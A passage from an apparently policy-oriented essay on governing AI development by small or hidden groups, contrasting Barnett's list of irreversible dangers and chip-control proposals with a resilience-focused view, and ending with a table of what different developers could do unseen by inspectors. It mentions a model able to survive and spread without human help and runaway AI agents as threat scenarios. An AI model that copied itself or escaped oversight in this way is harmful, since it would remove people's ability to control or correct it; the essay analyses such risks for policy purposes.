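- the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help

The last of these produces a system that copies itself, and the rest produce information, which people can copy for almost nothing. A government could later collect surplus chips at great expense, but it couldn't make people forget a published method.

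Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it could kill a great many people, if it could substantially help to build a system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A good automated researcher might therefore qualify while it still looked like an office tool.

A small hidden group is unlikely to produce the third item because it has too little computing power. It could more easily contribute to the first by publishing a method, or cause the fourth by stealing or leaking a large company's model. The danger from small groups therefore depends heavily on how well large companies guard their model weights.

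Barnett sees no clear warning before any of these points. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do, so the paper recommends acting early. It proposes that governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips over the internet instead. That would keep the chips in a few large buildings where officials can find them, but it would make every small laboratory dependent on a cloud company.

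The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some are more persuasive than others. It is hard to dispute that a leaked model can't be taken back. It is much less certain that ordinary progress in methods will make it possible to train a dangerous system on a few chips, because nobody knows how much computing such a system needs. If the danger turns out to be remote, following the advice to act early would also restrict a lot of harmless work in the meantime.

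### Resilience instead of prevention

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will affect the pace of AI's effects more than what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

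They call for institutional reform and describe the resilience of society as the most neglected defence. Resilience here is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. For example, companies can repair software flaws faster, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep backup systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies to stop the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would leave society brittle, because its safety would depend entirely on those policies working.

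This approach works against a hidden group even if nobody finds the group. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether it comes from twenty people in a rented office, a foreign government or a company's runaway AI agents. The approach also avoids the surveillance of innocent researchers that a search for unknown projects would involve.

Backups would help little if a single system could do harm from which nobody recovers, which is the case that worries Barnett. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a system is possible soon, and whether the first warning would be a disaster that society could survive. Both sides can still agree on a good deal. Even a government that wanted a ban would be wise to repair its software, because the ban would miss many small projects.

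A more relaxed view is that small projects hardly matter while large companies lead. Fitzgerald and colleagues leaned that way when they advised regulators to concentrate on the largest projects. This view is probably right as long as there is no ban. Whatever a group of twenty could do with an open model this year, several companies could do some months ago with far more computing power, and defenders can usually buy access to a better model than the group has. Inspectors with limited time would therefore do more good at a frontier laboratory than at a small project.

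A successful ban would weaken that argument. If the large companies stopped, the best lawful models would stop improving while hidden groups kept improving theirs. Those groups would be slow, and their models might remain worse than the defenders' for years. But no lawful developer would reach new abilities before them, so the authorities might learn about a dangerous ability only when someone used it.

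### The three kinds of developer compared

In the table, the open startup has the San Francisco laboratory's $1 billion, the hidden group has twenty members and 16 H100s, and the firm that moved abroad has whatever its new country can supply.

| Developer | What it could attempt | What would expose it | What could remain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that operates openly | Methods research tested at scale, several training runs around 10^26 FLOP, and heavy further training of open models | Its investors, staff, cloud bills and published results, as well as routine inspections | Forbidden experiments that it describes as permitted ones, and what it does with its models in-house |
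| Firm that moves abroad | The same research, within the limits of local chips and electricity, and publication of methods or weights for others to use | Its departure, former colleagues, publications, and any investors or suppliers still at home | Most of its daily work, if the host country refuses inspections |
| Hidden group | Cheap experiments on methods, small models from nothing, and light further training and private use of open models | A member or acquaintance who talks, purchase records that lead to its chips, an attempt to rent a large cluster, or a release | Nearly everything it does on its own chips, possibly its existence, and any copies of weights it has made |
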